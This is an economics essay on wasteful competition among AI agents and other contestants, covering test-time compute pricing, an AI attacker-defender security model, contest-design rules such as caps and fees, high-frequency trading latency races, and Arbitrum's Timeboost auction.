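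So part of the build-out counts as dissipation, but the published totals don't show how much. To estimate it, we would need to know how much computing each company would have bought without rivals, which no accounts record. Models of rival AI developers also include the danger of rushing an unsafe system, which the estimate would have to treat separately.

Competition between AI developers doesn't necessarily increase their energy use either. In Gui and Dai's model, a government chooses how much renewable power to build, and a developer then chooses how capable to make its AI. The computing, and therefore the energy, needed to reach capability x is proportional to x^(1+α), so at α = 1, doubling capability takes four times the energy. Competition from a second developer lowers profit margins. If the market is only moderately valuable, thinner margins make both developers more sensitive to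 the cost of energy and more inclined to use renewable power. If the market is valuable enough, margins stay high and both try to build the most capable AI they can, even with fossil fuels.

Unlike in a Tullock contest, competition here shrinks the prize, because two companies that undercut each other's prices may have less to gain from being ahead.

### Waste caused by the way customers pay

AI companies can also use too much computing because they profit from selling it, even when they aren't racing. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies test-time compute, the extra computing a language model uses to improve an answer, for instance by reasoning at length or by generating several answers and picking the best. Customers pay for all the text the model generates, including parts they never see. If the price is above the provider's cost, more computing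 means more profit.

They illustrate the problem with two providers that charge 25 percent more than their costs, and a user who values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The stronger provider can answer in two ways:

| | Little computing | Much computing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Value to the user | $1.40 | $1.80 |
| Provider's cost | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
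| User's gain | $1.09 | $0.55 |
| Provider's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |
| Total gain | $1.15 | $0.80 |

The weaker provider can offer the user a gain of at most 38 cents. The stronger one therefore keeps the customer with either option, and chooses the one that earns it 25 cents instead of 6. The extra computing costs 75 cents and makes the answer worth only 40 cents more.

To estimate the loss, Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated markets using the measured accuracy and output of 12 small open models. When nine models that don't reason at length answered school mathematics problems, the best possible total gain was 19 percent higher than the gain in equilibrium, so the market lost 16 percent of the possible gain. With three reasoning models, the loss was only about 0.6 percent. These figures depend on assumed profit margins and an assumed value for accuracy, and none of the data came from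 a real market.

The wasted computing is a real, sunk cost, and it adds less value than it uses up. But the provider's reward comes from the customer's bill, not from outdoing a rival. Stronger rivals would reduce the waste. If the weaker provider in the example could offer a gain of $1.00, the stronger one could keep the customer only by using little computing. In a Tullock contest, a stronger rival usually increases total spending.

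The proposed remedy is an auction in which providers offer a price and a quality. The provider with the best combination wins, and the user pays an amount that leaves them with the gain the runner-up offered. Since the winner's payment no longer depends on how much computing it uses, the winner chooses the amount of computing that maximizes the total gain. In the simulation without reasoning models, the auction cut computing from 16 generated answers per question to 2 and raised the total gain by 25 percent, partly because it also sends every question to the best provider.

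Users don't always benefit. In the two-provider example, the runner-up would bid its cost and offer a gain of 50 cents, so the user would get slightly less than the 55 cents from the ordinary market. The winning provider would receive the whole improvement. The auction also relies on someone being able to measure the quality of answers, and it is vulnerable to collusion among providers.

### Attackers and defenders

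Contest theory fits computer security much better. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI. The attacker's chance of breaking in follows a Tullock rule, and neither side recovers its investment. The attacker wants to take existing value and the defender wants to keep it, so both spend mostly to outdo each other.

Unlike the standard contest, the model gives the attacker's investment two effects. The investment makes attacks more powerful, and it makes the defender's AI less effective, because attackers study the defences they face and learn to evade them. Bono calls the second effect the adversarial discount.

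In Bono's formula, the chance of a breach is q₀h/[q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + E)]. Here q₀ is the chance before either side uses AI, h is the strength of the attack, which starts at 1, and E is the effective strength of the defender's AI. The following numbers illustrate how it works:

| Situation | h | E | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| Only the defender invests | 1 | 3 | 5.9% |
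| The attacker doubles its strength | 2 | 3 | 11.1% |
| The attack also halves the defence's effectiveness | 2 | 1.5 | 16.7% |

Both sides have now paid for AI, and the risk is almost back where it started. The defender can't give up its AI without raising the risk to 33 percent.

The more the defender has invested, the more the attacker can erode, so defensive spending can make AI attacks more worthwhile. Bono proves that, under certain conditions on how quickly attacks improve and defences erode, there is at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest. If it is the only equilibrium and each side adjusts gradually, spending settles there from any starting point instead of escalating endlessly. Where defences erode easily, however, both sides keep investing heavily at that equilibrium.

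Most of the paper concerns organizations that protect many systems. If an organization splits a fixed capacity for analysing threats equally among ten systems, a unit of attack is at the outset ten times as effective, relative to a unit of defence, as it would be with one system. If the systems share warnings and each gets half the benefit of the others' warnings, this factor falls from 10 to 1.8. With full sharing, it falls to 1. Spending on shared information can therefore help more than spending on stronger defences for each system.

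Bono then argues that organizations spend too much on their own protection and too little on sharing information. Attackers choose the target with the highest expected value, so when one company strengthens its defences, they move to another. A company that shares a warning helps all the others but receives only part of the benefit. Bono presents this as an economic argument rather than a result of the formal model, which has only one defender.

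The claim that private defence is a zero-sum contest between defenders seems too strong. If every company cuts its risk of a breach from 20 to 6 percent, the attacker does worse whichever company it chooses, and may give up some attacks. Spending that only redirects attacks is dissipation among the defenders. The rest buys real protection, although it would be unnecessary without attackers.

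## Contest rules that lower spending

Many contests between AI agents would have an organizer who can change the rules, such as a platform that gives a task to one of several agents, a firm that awards a contract, or an administrator who allocates a compute quota. The organizer decides how effort affects who wins, which largely determines how much the agents spend. A company defending itself against attackers can't change the rules of that contest.

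Economists who study contest design mostly look for rules that increase effort, because they usually have employees, students or inventors in mind. An organizer who wants agents to spend less can often do the reverse of what they recommend. The laboratory tests described here all used human subjects, so they are only indirect evidence about AI agents.

### Less decisive rules

Suppose two coding agents each submit a program that passes a platform's tests. If the platform pays only for the faster program, both agents have a reason to keep spending compute on tiny improvements. The platform could instead pick the winner by coin toss half the time and reward the faster program the other half.

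If effort affects the outcome only half the time, each agent competes as if the prize were half as large. In an all-pay auction for a prize of 100, two equal agents then spend a total of 50 on average instead of 100. In a Tullock contest with decisiveness r = 1, they spend 25 instead of 50. Lowering r to 0.5 instead would save the same amount.

Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, had the same people compete in pairs under several rules. Each person's performance was their effort multiplied by a random number, and each further unit of effort cost more than the last. For a prize of 100, the equilibrium predicts this total spending:

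| How the prize is awarded | Multiplier between 0.5 and 1.5 | Multiplier between 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The best performance wins | 100 | 50 |
| A lottery, with odds proportional to performance | 24 | 19 |

As predicted, people put in the most effort when the best performance always won. Sheremeta lists several other experiments in which people put in less effort when luck mattered more.

A less decisive rule can raise spending if the agents are very unequal. When A values the prize at 100 and B values it at 10, together they spend 5.5 on average in an all-pay auction, where B usually stays out. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, they spend a total of 9.1, because even a small effort gives B some chance.

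Randomness also makes it more likely that the agent who values the prize less will win it. Net value, which is the prize's value to the winner minus what both agents spend, reflects both this loss and the saving. If the agents value the prize at 100 and 50, net value averages 50 in a Tullock contest with r = 1 and 75 with a coin toss. If they value it at 100 and 10, the contest is better, averaging 83 compared with 55 for the coin toss.

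The platform needs to know who owns the agents, though not how much computing each one used. When r is below 1, an operator gains by splitting its effort among several accounts. At r = 0.5, splitting the same effort equally among four accounts doubles the operator's total weight. A random draw among all entrants also rewards extra accounts.

### Fewer contestants

In a Tullock contest with r = 1, reducing the number of agents from five to two lowers total spending from 80 to 50. The saving may be larger with people than theory predicts, because larger groups overbid more in the experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy.

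An organizer can also charge for entry. Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, give the example of the US communications regulator, which charged $200,000 to enter its contest to set the standard for high-definition television. The fee works like the cost of joining in the earlier free-entry example, again with r = 1 and a prize of 100:

| Entry fee | Agents that enter | Total effort | Total fees |
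|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 80 | 20 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 50 |

The agents still spend as much in total as the prize is worth, but the fee goes to the organizer, so a higher fee means the contest uses up fewer resources.

Fees also keep out the weakest agents. In Moldovanu and Sela's model, each agent knows its own ability but not its rivals', and the highest bid wins. If three agents compete for a single prize of 100, a fee of 4 keeps out the weakest 20 percent of potential entrants. An agent at that threshold wins only if both rivals are weaker, which happens 4 percent of the time, so its expected winnings are 4, equal to the fee.

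Limiting entry does not reduce spending in an all-pay auction between equal agents, because any two of them together spend the full value of the prize on average. Excluding the strongest agent can even increase spending. If three agents value the prize at 100, 50 and 49, only the first two bid, and they spend an average total of 37.5. Without the first agent, the other two are almost equal and spend an average total of 48.5.

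A firm that invites three agents to compete for a contract should choose them in a way that the agents' effort can't influence. If it takes the first three applicants, for example, agents will race to apply. The firm also has to check who owns the agents, because an operator that fills all three places with copies of its own agent can win with almost no effort.

### Shares instead of a single winner

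An administrator with 100 chip-hours could divide them among agents in proportion to effort, or hold a lottery for all of them in which each agent's chance of winning is proportional to its effort. If one agent's effort is x and its rivals' total effort is Y, it gets 100x/(x + Y) chip-hours for certain under sharing and has an x/(x + Y) chance of getting all 100 under the lottery.

The two rules give the same average winnings for every level of effort, so a risk-neutral agent makes the same choice under both. Two equal agents together spend half the prize either way. Sharing does reduce spending when it replaces an all-pay auction, in which the same agents would together spend the whole prize.

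Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014), in *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, tested whether people treat the two rules alike. Groups of four competed for a prize of 80. In some sessions each unit of effort cost 1, and in others an effort of e cost e²/30. The equilibrium effort was 15 in all four combinations of rule and cost.

| Version | Average effort | D in equilibrium | D observed |
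|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, constant cost per unit | 26.2 | 0.75 | 1.31 |
| Sharing, constant cost per unit | 23.0 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Lottery, rising cost | 29.0 | 0.38 | 1.97 |
| Sharing, rising cost | 17.7 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

The difference in effort between the lottery and sharing was large and statistically significant with a rising cost, but not statistically significant with a constant cost. Sharing also made people's choices less erratic.

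Rising costs did not restrain people in the lottery. They made large efforts expensive but small ones cheap, which seems to have drawn in people who would otherwise have stayed out. When the cost was constant, 8 of the 36 people usually chose an effort below 1, but when it rose, most chose between 20 and 30.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that sharing the prize might reduce overbidding because it produces no clear winner, so the pleasure of winning should matter less. It also removes much of the risk and shows people more directly how their effort affects their payoff. The experiment can't separate these explanations. For AI agents, clearer feedback should help any agent that learns by trial and error, but the lack of a clear winner matters only if an agent's objective rewards winning.

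Sharing the prize can also attract more contestants. An earlier experiment, reported in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010), found that sharing led to more entry and more total achievement than awarding a single prize, because it discouraged weaker contestants less. An employer might welcome the extra effort, but in a rent-seeking contest it means more waste.

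The administrator must measure each agent's effort accurately, because each unit it measures increases that agent's share. Operators can't increase their total share by splitting the same effort among several accounts. But some prizes lose value when divided among agents, for example if half a compute quota is too small to finish a job.

### Several prizes

An organizer can also divide the prize money by rank. Moldovanu and Sela asked how to divide a fixed sum to get the most effort when the two highest bidders win first and second prize and everyone pays their bid. If each unit of effort costs the same as the last, a single prize is best. An organizer who can award at most two prizes gets the least effort by making them equal.

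But the saving can be small. In their example with three agents, the most able agent possible pays half as much per unit of effort as the least able. Their formulas imply that the agents spend a total of 84 competing for a single prize of 100, and 79 competing for two prizes of 50. Three identical agents that know one another's abilities would spend a total of 100 in both cases.

A more effective way to reduce spending is to guarantee a share of the prize to the agent that comes last. If two agents compete for prizes of 70 and 30, each is sure of at least 30, so they compete only for the other 40. In an all-pay auction they spend a total of 40, instead of the 100 they would spend if the winner took everything. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, they spend 20 instead of 50. An administrator could give each agent 30 chip-hours and let them compete for the remaining 40. The administrator would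 need a reliable list of who is entitled to a share, because otherwise operators will register more agents to collect more guarantees.

When each further unit of effort costs more than the last, dividing the prize can increase effort. In a version of Moldovanu and Sela's example where costs rise with the square of effort, agents make the most effort when about 63 percent of the prize money goes to first place and 37 percent to second. *Effort-Maximizing Contests* shows that giving a prize to nearly every contestant can maximize effort.

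Yet in Moldovanu and Sela's example, the second prize lowers the agents' total costs from 84 to 80. The most able agents give up their most expensive units of effort, while weaker agents add cheaper ones. If effort is measured in chip-hours, the agents would use more computing but spend less on it.

### Spending caps

A cap on each agent's spending can backfire in an all-pay auction between unequal agents. The table applies the formulas that Che and Gale (1998) derived in *Caps on Political Lobbying* to the earlier example, where A values the prize at 100, B values it at 50 and a coin toss settles ties:

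| Cap on each agent | Average total spending | A's chance of winning | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 75% | 50 |
| 30 | 37.5 | 75% | 50 |
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 35 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 55 |

When bids are capped at 20, both agents bid 20 because A can no longer outbid B. They also bid the maximum when the cap is 10, but this cap is low enough to reduce total spending.

In this example, a cap between 18.75 and 25 raises spending, and only a cap below 18.75 lowers it. Even then, the contest isn't necessarily less wasteful, because B wins the prize more often. Net value rises only if the cap is below 12.5.

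This problem does not occur when the same two agents compete in a Tullock contest with r = 1. A cap of 15 reduces A's spending from 22.2 to 15. B responds by raising its spending from 11.1 to 12.4, but the total still falls from 33.3 to 27.4.

In the all-pay auction, the problem depends on settling ties by coin toss. *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions* (Szech, 2015) shows that each way of settling ties leads to different equilibria. With a cap of 20, the agents together spend an average of 18 if A wins every tie and 22 if B does, compared with 40 if a coin decides. When one agent is sure to win ties, its rival can't get an even chance by bidding the maximum. *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (Pastine and Pastine, 2006) similarly finds that if the politician favours one lobbyist's position, tightening a cap that already limits spending always lowers average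 contributions.

An organizer rarely knows what the prize is worth to each agent. Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, show that a lower cap may raise spending in a given contest but always lowers expected total spending before anyone knows the valuations. A low cap is therefore reasonable for an organizer who runs many contests between different agents.

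A cap can attract newcomers, though, because it lowers the bid needed to match the leaders. Under a cap of 10, nine agents that each value the prize at 100 would all bid 10, spending 90 in total, and a tenth agent would break even. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* (Drazen, Limão and Stratmann, 2004) describes another way caps can add contestants. In its model, a moderate cap strengthens each lobby's bargaining position against the politician, so more lobbies form and total contributions may rise.

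Contestants can also evade a cap. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in a comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, mention Ehud Barak's party, which won the 1999 Israeli election and was fined $3.2 million for breaking campaign finance law. They also cite the University of Oregon, which followed strict rules on recruiting athletes but spent $3 million on a football locker room. If contestants with the same costs can exceed a cap by paying fines or using less efficient methods, bids fall but average total outlay stays the same.

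In their 2006 reply, Che and Gale argue that a cap of this kind can still raise total costs if the contestants' own costs differ and the penalty for exceeding the cap is non-monetary, such as a suspension. Such a penalty adds proportionally more to the stronger contestant's costs, which are lower to begin with, so the rivals become more evenly matched and compete harder. Fines leave total costs unchanged.

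A platform that runs every agent on its own machines can enforce a cap by stopping each agent at the limit. If the agents run elsewhere, the platform has to rely on the cloud provider's records or inspect the hardware. Either way, it may not detect computing done beforehand, such as training a model specially for the contest.

### Fees on effort

A fee makes each unit of effort more expensive without limiting how much an agent can buy. Suppose two agents compete for a prize of 100 in a Tullock contest with r = 1, and each unit of effort costs 1 to produce. The organizer then adds a fee per unit:

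| Fee per unit | Total outlay | Resources used | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 50 | 10 | 40 |

A fee equal to the unit cost halves the resources used, and the other half of what the agents spend becomes revenue. The agents are no better or worse off, and their odds of winning don't change. Kaplan and Wettstein's result implies the same for an all-pay auction in which the agents' valuations differ but their costs are the same. Base's minimum gas price is a fee of this kind.

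The fee has no effect if the organizer adds the revenue to the prize. With a fee of 1 per unit, an agent that buys 40 percent of the units pays 40 percent of the fees and has a 40 percent chance of winning the total. On average it recovers what it paid, so both agents again buy 25 units. The organizer can avoid this by spending the revenue on something unrelated to the contest, as long as nobody wastes resources competing for that money.

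A fee also doesn't reduce the amount of computing used if the supply is fixed. In the earlier example, two agents bid the price of 100 chip-hours up to 0.50 per chip-hour. A fee of 0.20 per chip-hour would lower what suppliers receive to 0.30, but the agents would still use all 100 chip-hours.

A fee that rises with effort can also reduce the agents' total spending. In the example with a prize of 100, suppose an agent that buys x units pays a total fee of 0.075x². Each agent then buys 10 units and pays a fee of 7.5. Together they spend 35 instead of 50, and only the 20 spent on units is used up.

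The experimental evidence on rising costs is mixed. In the lottery that Chowdhury and colleagues ran, rising costs did not reduce effort. But they also cite an experiment by Müller and Schotter in which people overbid in all-pay auctions when costs were constant and underbid when costs rose.

The provider or scheduler of the computing is best placed to collect a fee because it already measures use. A flat fee per unit requires only an accurate meter. A per-unit fee that rises with use also requires knowing which accounts belong to the same operator, since an operator could otherwise pay less by dividing its use among many accounts. Under either fee, agents will shift toward unmetered kinds of effort.

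### Handicaps and head starts

Sheremeta reports that experiments with lottery contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments have found the discouragement effect, where weaker contestants give up and stronger ones relax. According to Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, this effect is larger for weaker contestants.

Organizers who want more effort try to even out contestants' chances of winning. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee describe an experiment with schoolchildren in which extra training for the disadvantaged group improved overall performance. They also cite experiments in which quotas increased both effort and participation. In a rent-seeking contest, such increases would add to the waste, because the extra effort creates nothing of value.

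Suppose again that A values the prize at 100 and B values it at 50 in an all-pay auction. If the organizer handicaps A by counting its bids at half their size, the agents become evenly matched, and average total spending doubles from 37.5 to 75. If the organizer instead counts A's bids double, B stays out more often and the total falls to 18.75. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, spending rises from 33.3 to 37.5 with the handicap and falls to 24 when A's effort counts double.

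Favouring one agent also reduces spending when the two are equal. If both value the prize at 100 and one has a head start of 30, the other must bid more than 30 to have any chance. On average they spend 70 in total instead of 100, and the favoured agent keeps the other 30 as profit. No value is lost if the favoured agent wins more often, because the prize is worth the same to both.

A firm could keep the agent that already holds a contract unless a rival is clearly better. It would need a reliable record of each agent's past work and a way to compare the rival's offer with the current holder's. A scheduler could likewise give priority to the current holder of a compute quota.

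However, if holding a contract gives an agent an advantage in the next contest, agents will spend more to win the first one. A permanent preference may also protect an agent long after a better one has appeared. If the organizer handicaps strong agents, they can gain by hiding their strength. The organizer can avoid fights over who gets the advantage by assigning it by lot, provided operators can't improve their odds by entering more agents.

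## Selling the advantage instead of racing for it

An organizer that controls the prize, or an advantage in getting it, can sell it instead of holding a contest, and charge only the buyer. Suppose agent A values a prize at 100 and agent B values it at 50. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, they use up resources worth about 33 in total, and B still wins a third of the time. In a second-price auction, each does best to bid its own valuation, so A wins and pays 50. That payment is a transfer to the seller, and the prize always goes to the agent that values it more.

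A sale can reduce waste even if it increases spending. If both agents value the prize at 100, both bid 100 in an auction and the winner pays 100. D is then 1, compared with 0.5 in the Tullock contest, but the auction uses up almost no resources because the payment is revenue for the seller. A fee on effort also turns some spending into revenue, but the agents keep racing, while a sale can remove their reason to race.

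### Races between trading firms

Suppose a trading firm has offered to sell a share for £10.00 on a stock exchange, and news from another market raises the share's value to £10.02. The firm tries to cancel its offer while other firms try to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so only the fastest firm succeeds. Economists call this a latency race, where latency is the delay before a message arrives.

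Firms have to pay for speed in advance, whether or not they win. In 2010 a company finished a new cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. The cable cut a message's round trip from 16 to 13 thousandths of a second, but microwave links soon made it obsolete. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of price gaps between the two largest investments that track the S&P 500 share index fell from 97 thousandths of a second to 7. The profit from each gap hardly changed, so firms had to be faster to earn roughly the same profit.

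These races are hard to see in ordinary exchange records, which leave out failed attempts. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used a fuller record from the London Stock Exchange, containing every message about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, including attempts to buy or cancel that came too late.

Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races per day, or about one a minute. The winner most commonly beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth only about £2, but races accounted for 22 percent of trading volume in these shares. Six firms won 82 percent of the races. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the first loser's but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

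Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about £60 million a year in British shares. Extending the estimate to stock markets worldwide gives roughly $5 billion a year, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how one defines a race. These figures measure the prize, V. Firms keep their spending on speed private, so the dissipation ratio is unknown.

Other investors also pay for the races, because a firm that expects to lose money on outdated offers charges more for making any offer. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would lower this cost of trading by 17 percent.

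### Trading in batches

An exchange can end most of these races without selling anything. Cramton, Budish and Shim propose in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that exchanges hold auctions at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect all orders that arrive during an interval and process them together at a single price.

A lead of 10 millionths of a second would then matter only if one firm's order arrived just before an auction closed and its rival's arrived just after. With an auction every tenth of a second, that would happen about one time in 10,000. Otherwise, both orders would be in the same batch.

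The firm with the outdated offer at £10.00 would usually have time to cancel it. If it didn't, the firms that wanted the share would have to outbid one another, and the price would rise to almost £10.02. The gain that now goes to the fastest buyer would go to the seller, and firms would compete by offering the seller more money instead of spending it on cables.

### How Timeboost works

Arbitrum, a rollup that competes with Base, is the main test of selling a speed advantage. It used to process transactions in order of arrival, so arbitrage bots sent many copies of the same transaction so that one might arrive first. On 17 April 2025, Arbitrum began auctioning a head start through a system called Timeboost.

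Each auction covers one minute. Bidders have 45 seconds to submit secret bids, and bidding closes 15 seconds before the minute begins. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid or a minimum called the reserve price, originally 0.001 ether (a few dollars). During the winner's minute, Arbitrum processes the winner's transactions as they arrive and delays everyone else's by 200 milliseconds. The payment goes to the Arbitrum DAO, an organization whose members vote on how to run the network.

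In *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, Capponi and Zhu (2025) model the race as a Tullock contest with r = 1, where effort is the number of copies a trader sends. Each copy takes a random time to arrive, and under their assumptions a trader's chance of being first equals its share of all copies.

With the head start, another trader can win only if none of the auction winner's copies arrives within the first 200 milliseconds. In that case, each trader's chance of winning depends on its share of the copies. The other traders send fewer copies because each copy is less likely to succeed.

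Suppose three traders compete for opportunities worth 100, each copy costs 1, and the average copy takes 20 times as long to arrive as the head start lasts. Capponi and Zhu's equations then give the following:

| | Without the auction | With the auction |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on copies by the auction winner | – | 20.3 |
| Spending on copies by each other trader | 22.2 | 5.0 |
| Total spending on copies | 66.7 | 30.3 |
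| Price of the head start | – | 66.7 |
| Traders' combined profit | 33.3 | 3.0 |

The auction reduces spending on copies by more than half, and a head start four times as long would reduce that spending to 12.8. Total spending, including the price of the head start, rises from 66.7 to 97. In this model the platform also collects the fees for failed copies, so its revenue rises.

The traders are much worse off. Each is willing to bid the full difference in profit between having the head start and not having it, so the winner ends up with no more profit than the losers. This gives them a strong reason to avoid bidding against one another.

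### The first two months

To test the model, Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four other networks (Avalanche, Base, Optimism and Polygon) from two months before Timeboost's launch to two months after. They counted a transaction as repeated if the same sender had sent an identical one in about the previous two seconds. Relative to the other networks, repeated transactions on Arbitrum fell by about 0.7 standard deviations, and revenue rose by about the same amount.

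Capponi and Zhu also compared Arbitrum before and after the launch, adjusting for trading volume and fees. The results imply that repeated transactions fell by 36 to 44 percent, depending on the adjustments, though the smaller estimate is only weakly significant.

The comparison between networks is stronger evidence because it accounts for changes that affected the whole market. But only one network adopted the auction, so anything else that changed on Arbitrum that spring could look like an effect of Timeboost.

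The increase in revenue is less informative. Capponi and Zhu's measure of Arbitrum's revenue includes only auction payments and fees from failed repeated transactions. Since the auction payments were new, this measure had to rise unless those fees fell by more than the auction brought in. The Block's *Arbitrum transaction ordering system Timeboost generates $2 million in fees* reports that Timeboost earned about $2 million in its first three months.

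The bidders seem to have kept far more than the model predicts. Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *TimeBoost*, estimated what the two main buyers, the trading firms Wintermute and Selini Capital, earned from the head start in August 2025. These firms watch prices on large exchanges such as Binance and trade on Arbitrum before prices there catch up. Together they paid $579,000 for the head start and made about $1.07 million from their trades, or $2.14 million excluding the trades that lost money. The auction collected between 27 and 54 percent of the estimated profit.

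One reason is that bidders couldn't predict the next minute's profits well. Their bids were only weakly correlated with the profits they made in that minute, though they were better at recognizing when the next half hour would be profitable. Another reason is that only two firms were bidding seriously.

### How the price collapsed

*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) gives a much less favourable account. Its latest version covers 494,608 auctions and 48.5 million priority transactions, up to April 2026. Wintermute, Selini Capital and a reseller called Kairos won 99.74 percent of the auctions, and 30.49 percent of all priority transactions failed.

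The price of a minute's head start averaged between $10 and $30 for much of the period, but fell to $5.65 after February 2026. Arbitrum's auctions raised about $7.1 million in total.

*Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to 12 February, when Wintermute and Selini stopped bidding seriously and began to get their head start through Kairos. Kairos buys whole minutes and lets other traders use them for individual transactions. This suits traders who can't predict a whole minute and need the head start for only a small part of it. Messias and Ferreira Torres report that the average auction winner used its head start in only 11 percent of the blocks in its minute.

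Over the next six days, Kairos won 99.6 percent of the auctions. It usually bid 0.004 ether and paid little more than the reserve price of 0.001. On 17 February an unidentified bidder began bidding just under 0.004, which forced Kairos to pay almost its full bid. Arbitrum then raised the reserve price to 0.0075 ether, and almost everyone stopped bidding. Only 194 of about 10,000 auctions in the following week received a bid.

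When Arbitrum restored the old reserve price, Wintermute and Selini resumed bidding but stayed close to the minimum, and Kairos won 78 percent of the auctions. The winner typically paid 14.8 percent of the highest bid, compared with 62.7 percent before 12 February. The two trading firms' estimated arbitrage profits, before paying for access, stayed about the same.

A second-price auction makes this arrangement stable. Kairos could bid high to protect its position while paying only the low second bid. If Wintermute had tried to win the minute for itself, it would have had to pay Kairos's high bid. Öz and colleagues suggest that Arbitrum could switch to a first-price auction, where a buyer that wants to pay little has to bid low and is therefore easy to outbid.

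They found no direct evidence of an agreement. Wintermute and Selini may have had less use for a whole minute once they could buy access through Kairos. Much of what traders pay Kairos isn't recorded on the blockchain, so it isn't clear who kept the money that Arbitrum lost.

### How far the two studies agree

The 30 percent failure rate doesn't contradict Capponi and Zhu's finding that copying fell. Priority transactions didn't exist before Timeboost, so there is no earlier rate to compare it with. Most priority transactions are also arbitrage attempts, which fail more often than ordinary payments.

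Messias and Ferreira Torres also give figures for the whole network:

| Share of all Arbitrum transactions | Before Timeboost | After Timeboost |
|---|---|---|
| Failed, without priority | 13.83% | 11.23% |
| Failed, with priority | – | 1.38% |
| All failed transactions | 13.83% | 12.61% |

They conclude that Timeboost moved spam into the fast lane instead of eliminating it. But the total failure rate fell by about a tenth, even counting the failed priority transactions. This is in the same direction as Capponi and Zhu's result, though the drop is much smaller.

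The two measures count different things, since a repeated transaction can succeed and an unrepeated one can fail. The network-wide figures also have no comparison group, so other changes over the year could have raised or lowered the failure rate.

Timing explains the disagreement about revenue. Capponi and Zhu's data end in June 2025, when Wintermute and Selini were still bidding against each other, eight months before the price collapsed.

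Two firms and a reseller won nearly every auction, which is bad for Arbitrum's revenue and for smaller traders but isn't evidence of waste. If one firm could always buy the head start cheaply, it would transfer less money to Arbitrum and have little reason to send extra copies of its transactions.

Resale is more of a problem because it can restart the race inside the fast lane. Priority transactions sent through Kairos failed 40.8 percent of the time. Messias and Ferreira Torres examined one block in which Kairos had submitted six transactions and the last four failed. When they ran each one separately at the start of the block, all six succeeded, so the earlier transactions had apparently taken the opportunity the later ones were meant to capture. The four that failed paid Kairos nothing, and extra attempts are cheap when a reseller charges only for success.

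### Arbitrum's next auction

Arbitrum first tried to fix Timeboost by adjusting the reserve price. It planned to recalculate the price every minute from 27 April 2026, according to Offchain Labs' *Announcement of Dynamic Reserve Price Change* (2026). Öz and colleagues had tested a similar idea on past data, using a reserve price that rose when ether's price became more volatile. With that reserve price, the auction would have collected at least 80 percent of the sum of the highest bids if bidders hadn't changed their behaviour in response.

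In September 2026 Arbitrum voted to replace Timeboost. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) describes the replacement, in which traders attach a fee to each transaction and the network processes the transactions with the highest fees first. Each round will last 125 milliseconds, so traders will bid on opportunities they can already see.

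Base already works this way, and Flashblocks increased the number of such auctions from one to ten every two seconds. Anchuri and colleagues of Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, estimate that the change lowered the fees arbitrage bots offered by 59 percent of their earlier average. They also found that bots lost to rivals that had offered less but arrived earlier in at most 2.7 percent of contested opportunities by value, so price usually mattered more than speed.

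But this kind of auction hasn't stopped spam on Base. Capponi and Zhu explain that bots offer no priority fee for many opportunities, so the network settles ties by time of arrival, which rewards sending copies of the same transaction. Losing bots still pay fees for their failed transactions, which makes the auction partly all-pay.

### Ethereum's deposits

Ethereum eliminated most of the physical resources used in its contest without holding an auction. In September 2022 it switched from mining, which Bitcoin still uses, to staking. Participants deposit ether, and the network picks one at random to add each block. A participant's chance of being picked is proportional to its deposit.

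Participants can withdraw their deposits later, but the network confiscates part of a deposit if its owner breaks certain rules. Buying more computers doesn't improve anyone's chances.

The Crypto Carbon Ratings Institute estimated that the switch cut the network's electricity use by more than 99.98 percent, from about 23 terawatt-hours a year to 0.0026. It estimated the new figure by measuring the power that several computers drew while running the new software and scaling the result up to the whole network. Consensys, an Ethereum software company, commissioned the study, but even a large error would leave most of the saving. The worldwide saving was somewhat smaller because some miners moved their equipment to other cryptocurrencies.

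Depositors still bear a cost, since they could have used the money elsewhere. Suppose the network pays out 100 a year and depositors could earn 4 percent on other investments. They add deposits until 100 is only 4 percent of the total, which happens at 2,500. By then they are giving up 100 a year in other income, so competition has used up their profit just as free entry does in mining. (In practice, Ethereum also raises the total reward somewhat as deposits grow.)

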